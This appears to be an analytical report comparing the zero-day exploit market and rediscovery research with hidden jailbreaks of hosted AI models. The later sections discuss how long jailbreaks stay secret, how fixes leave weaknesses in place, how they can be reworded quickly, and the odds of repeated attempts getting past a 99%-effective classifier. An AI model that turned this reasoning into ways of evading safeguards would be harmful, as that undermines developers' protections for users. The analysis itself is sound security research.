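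### How the zero-day trade works

A zero-day usually starts with a researcher who reads code, or runs a fuzzer on it, until they find a flaw. Ablon and Bogart (2017) interviewed professional researchers for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the research organisation RAND. One company said finding a flaw took about a month on average, and another said two to three weeks. The researcher then writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to get into somebody's computer. Writing one took a median of 22 days at BUSBY, Ablon and Bogart's name for the firm whose records they obtained.

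Many of the customers are governments, which want exploits for spying or police work. They often can't reveal which product they plan to attack, so researchers have to guess what will sell. One team said 99% of its exploits went to customers, while another put its share at about half.

Brokers buy exploits from finders and resell them. One broker, Zerodium, published a price list and advertised rewards of $1 million or more for ways to break into Apple's iOS. A research firm told RAND that its prices were three to five times those on Zerodium's list, so published prices can be a poor guide to what exploits sell for. Ablon and Bogart think scarcity explains more of the price than labour does. They mention that the FBI reportedly spent about $1 million on a technique for unlocking a single iPhone.

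Software makers compete with these buyers by offering bounties. But Herr, Schneier and Morris write in *Taking Stock* (2017) that malicious buyers will almost always pay more than the maker, sometimes far more. Criminals also buy and use zero-days, although most attacks rely on flaws that already have a patch, because many people are slow to install it.

A government that holds a zero-day has to choose between using it and protecting its own citizens, who may run the same software. US agencies make this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). They weigh the flaw's value for intelligence and police work against the danger to the public if it stays unpatched. If they report the flaw to the software's maker, it can be fixed, and the agencies eventually lose the use of it.

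The decision depends heavily on how likely someone else is to find the flaw. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose a flaw held by the National Security Agency (NSA). Two critics it quotes, Dave Aitel and Matt Tait, doubt that the VEP can settle such technical questions.

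Secret exploits can also be stolen. A group called the Shadow Brokers published NSA hacking tools, one of which made the destructive WannaCry worm possible. Herr and colleagues found that only one of five serious flaws in the leak had already been discovered by somebody else. They warn against treating this as a 20% rediscovery rate, because nobody outside the government knows what else the NSA held.

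### Attacks that began before disclosure

In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012), two researchers at the security company Symantec, found a way to detect zero-day attacks after the event. Using data from 11 million computers whose owners had agreed to share it, they checked whether malicious files that exploited known flaws had appeared on a computer before the flaws became public. They identified 18 zero-days, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to a zero-day attack. The attacks began between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, according to eWeek, with an average of 312 days.

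The true average could well be longer, because the method works only for flaws that eventually become public and misses those that attackers are still using in secret. Bilge and Dumitras also found that attacks on a flaw increased up to 100,000-fold after disclosure, as other attackers learned of it.

Google publishes a yearly count of zero-days that attackers have used. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Google could say who was behind 42 of the 90, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). Google linked 18 to spyware companies and their customers, at least ten to Chinese espionage groups and nine to criminals.

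The count includes only attacks that someone detected and disclosed, and all 90 flaws have patches. Some attacks from 2025 will probably come to light later. The totals also change as detection improves or attackers become more careful. Mobile zero-days rose from nine to 15, partly because researchers had uncovered more complete chains of the flaws that attackers combine to take over a phone. Browser zero-days fell to a record low. Charrier and colleagues think that browsers have become harder to attack and that attackers have become better at hiding.

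### One firm's private stock

BUSBY gave Ablon and Bogart records of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, which let them study exploits that no count of attacks would include. By March 2016, the flaws behind 40% of these exploits were public and those behind 38% were still secret. Some of the other flaws had disappeared when the software's maker rewrote the code for other reasons, and the status of the rest was uncertain.

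The records give an approximate reporting rate. BUSBY disclosed eight of the 207 flaws, or about 4%, either because it thought somebody else was about to find them or because it wanted an example for teaching or marketing. Other people independently found and published 75, or 36%. BUSBY left an estimated 20 to 30 recent exploits out of the records because of current operations, so its true reporting rate was probably lower.

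Ablon and Bogart estimated how long exploits stay secret using survival analysis, a medical research method that accounts for patients still alive when a study ends. They applied it to 127 exploits with a known discovery date. A quarter became public within 1.5 years and half within 5.1 years, but a quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. The average was 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.4 to 8.8. This average is partly an extrapolation, because about half of the exploits were still secret. No type of flaw lasted significantly longer than another, though the sample was small for such comparisons.

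The study's most quoted figure is that outsiders find and disclose 5.76% of a stock of exploits in a year, which is hard to reconcile with the lifespans. At that constant rate, an average exploit would last about 17 years instead of 6.9. If a quarter become public within 1.5 years, the rate during that time is about 17% a year.

The two results differ partly because the yearly figure covers a larger stock, including exploits of uncertain status. The yearly figure is also a median across years that varied widely, and a median can fail to reflect occasional bad years. When Ablon and Bogart used 30-day periods, the median was zero, even though dozens of the exploits became public. The 5.76% figure therefore probably underestimates the risk to a newly found exploit.

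Exploit researchers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits stopped working because the software changed. Fewer failed because someone else found the same flaw. None of the researchers believed a customer had exposed an exploit by using it, though they rarely learn what customers do. BUSBY bought nine of its exploits from outsiders, and seven became public after an average of only 1.4 years. The sellers may have offered the same flaws to other people, or the flaws may have been easier to find.

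### Why another study found more rediscovery

Herr and colleagues examined how often two people independently report the same flaw. They gathered 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, from the records of four software projects. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if a second person or organisation reported it before it became public.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Reported more than once | Rediscovery rate |
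|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These rates are higher than most earlier estimates. Ozment, for example, found just under 8% in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. Herr and colleagues think their own rates are probably too low, because people have little reason to report a flaw once it is public, and projects don't always record a second report. OpenSSL's records list only one finder for the Heartbleed flaw, although two groups found it within days of each other.

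The disagreement with RAND comes partly from the choice of flaws. Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people reported, often for a bounty, whereas BUSBY chose flaws that would make useful weapons and looked for them with specialist skills. Flaws that are harder to find probably attract fewer duplicate reports. Figures from the bounty company Bugcrowd support this, as it received duplicates for 16.9% of the most severe flaws and 28.1% of those one level below.

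The rest of the gap may be smaller than it looks. RAND's figure for 90 days is below 1%, while Herr and colleagues found 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android after three months. But BUSBY's early losses imply a rate of 17% a year, which, if steady, would give nearly 5% in 90 days. That is about half the Chrome figure and still well below the Android one.

Both studies can count an overlap only if somebody eventually discloses the flaw, so they miss cases where two governments know about the same flaw and both keep it secret. The chance that an enemy or a criminal also has a given secret exploit is therefore higher than either study's rate, but nobody knows by how much.

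### AI and rediscovery in 2026

These studies predate AI systems that can find large numbers of flaws. In April 2026, Willison (2026) quoted the programmer Willy Tarreau on reports to the security list for Linux, the open-source operating system. The list had gone from two or three reports a week two years earlier to five to ten a day, with most of the recent ones correct. It was also receiving duplicate reports of bugs from different people every day, which Tarreau said had "never happened before".

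A Linux kernel patch from May tells anyone who finds a bug with AI's help to treat it as public, on the grounds that several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, complained of "enormous duplication" from people running the same tools, according to TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the same problem at curl. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes another open-source developer, Jeremy Stanley, who was tempted to stop keeping AI-found flaws secret while they awaited a fix, because other people could easily find them.

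Yet different tools find different flaws. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a test in which the company Echo ran three AI models on the same open-source code. The models found 121 possible flaws, of which 100 came from only one model and one came from all three. Running each model twice would help show how much of the difference was due to chance.

Google compared an AI bug finder with a fuzzer on Chrome's JavaScript engine. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) found a 25% overlap between the vulnerabilities the two tools had reported over six months. He thinks this method tends to underestimate the overlap, which was roughly 60% in separate experiments. Even at 60%, each tool could find many flaws that the other couldn't.

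AI has therefore made rediscovery much more common among people who use the same tools, but somebody with an unusual method may still keep an exploit secret for years. The same may be true of jailbreaks. If a criminal finds one with an automated attack tool that developers also use, the developers will probably find it soon too, but a jailbreak that takes months of original work could stay secret much longer.

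### Where the comparison holds

Secrecy preserves the value of both exploits and jailbreaks. BUSBY's 4% reporting rate shows how rarely a professional seller may disclose what it finds. That rate shouldn't be applied to everyone who finds a jailbreak, because many are researchers or hobbyists who want credit. It is a better guide to what a criminal business would do, although such a business might not share BUSBY's teaching and marketing reasons for disclosing.

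Someone who finds a software exploit or a jailbreak can report it or try to sell it. The finder of an exploit can more easily see what a buyer might pay, because brokers have advertised prices. Someone who finds a jailbreak and knows of no buyer may be more likely to report it, use it or forget about it. Any organised private trade in jailbreaks should therefore be smaller than the trade in exploits.

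Public counts of zero-days and jailbreaks both lag behind their use, though the known delays for jailbreaks are shorter. Attackers used the zero-days in the Symantec study for an average of 312 days before disclosure. One family of jailbreak prompts stayed on Discord for 109 days before it reached public websites, and the man who broke into Mexican government agencies used his jailbreak for about seven weeks. Two cases are too few to establish an average, and they exclude every jailbreak that is still secret.

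### Where the comparison breaks down

The number of secrets people hold at any time depends on how often they find one and how long each lasts. BUSBY found about 15 exploits a year. If each lasts 6.9 years on average, a firm working at that rate will eventually hold about 100. If the firm dealt in jailbreaks that lasted two months, it would need to find more than 600 a year to hold as many. Each difference between exploits and jailbreaks affects how often people find them, how long they last, or both.

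The biggest difference in lifespan comes from how developers fix hosted models. A software patch protects only people who install it, and it can show attackers where the flaw was. BUSBY also had 13 exploits for products that nobody maintains, so their flaws will never be patched. A developer can change a hosted model for every user at once. It can also retire the model, which ends any jailbreak that doesn't work on the replacement. ChatGPT is four years old, so no jailbreak for it could have lasted as long as BUSBY's average exploit.

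Hidden jailbreaks don't last nearly as long as hidden exploits because developers can fix AI models centrally. A developer can't deliberately fix a jailbreak it doesn't know about, but the jailbreak may stop working anyway when the developer replaces the model, which happens within months for leading models. Exploits, too, mostly stopped working because software changed for unrelated reasons.

Someone with a software exploit can test it in a private laboratory and then use it against a victim who may never notice, whereas a jailbreak for a hosted model has to run on the developer's systems. Hidden jailbreaks are therefore fewer and don't last as long, especially if their owners use them heavily. This matters less to someone who needs only a few answers.

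Jailbreaks also vary more than exploits in how reliably and broadly they work. An exploit has to work reliably enough to get an attacker into a system, which is why it can take weeks to build. A jailbreak may work one time in ten, or only for phishing emails, and still be useful. FAR.AI described a model that took ten minutes to jailbreak for some requests, which suggests that people can find minor jailbreaks easily. If these count, hidden jailbreaks probably outnumber hidden exploits. Universal jailbreaks for the best-defended models may be much rarer, since thousands of hours of testing found none for Fable 5 before its release.

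A hidden jailbreak may last longer if it works on several companies' models, though several developers then have a chance to notice it. In software, one of BUSBY's flaws similarly survived in another company's product after Microsoft had patched the same code. But jailbreaks may carry over even without shared code, as when 11 from 0DIN's existing catalogue worked on Fable 5.

Uncensored models reduce the demand for jailbreaks, while nothing closely comparable reduces the demand for exploits. A government that wants to read a suspect's messages needs a way into that particular phone, but someone who wants an AI model's help can often use an uncensored one, and a government may be able to build its own. Hidden jailbreaks should therefore be fewer than hidden exploits and lose their value sooner as open-weight models catch up.

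But the harm from a jailbreak can last much longer than the jailbreak itself. Somebody could use a jailbroken leading model for a week to find zero-days, and then keep those for years.

Fixes for jailbreaks may also block a technique without removing the weakness behind it. Software patches can have the same problem. BUSBY had 24 exploits for flaws very close to others in the same code, and nine were still secret after the neighbouring flaws were patched. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading AI models to patch six serious software flaws, and the patches often closed only some of the routes an attacker could take. Still, programmers can usually find and correct faulty code, whereas nobody can yet do the same for whatever makes a model give in to an unusual request.

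If Anthropic's classifier for the Amazon technique blocked exactly 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. However, the failed attempts might attract attention.

Incomplete fixes increase the number of hidden jailbreaks, because one weakness can support many versions. They also let the weakness outlast any one version. Skilled users may therefore lose access less often than forum complaints that jailbreaks stop working within a week suggest. BUSBY would typically need more than a month to find and build a replacement for a lost exploit, but someone who understands why a jailbreak worked might need only an afternoon to reword it.
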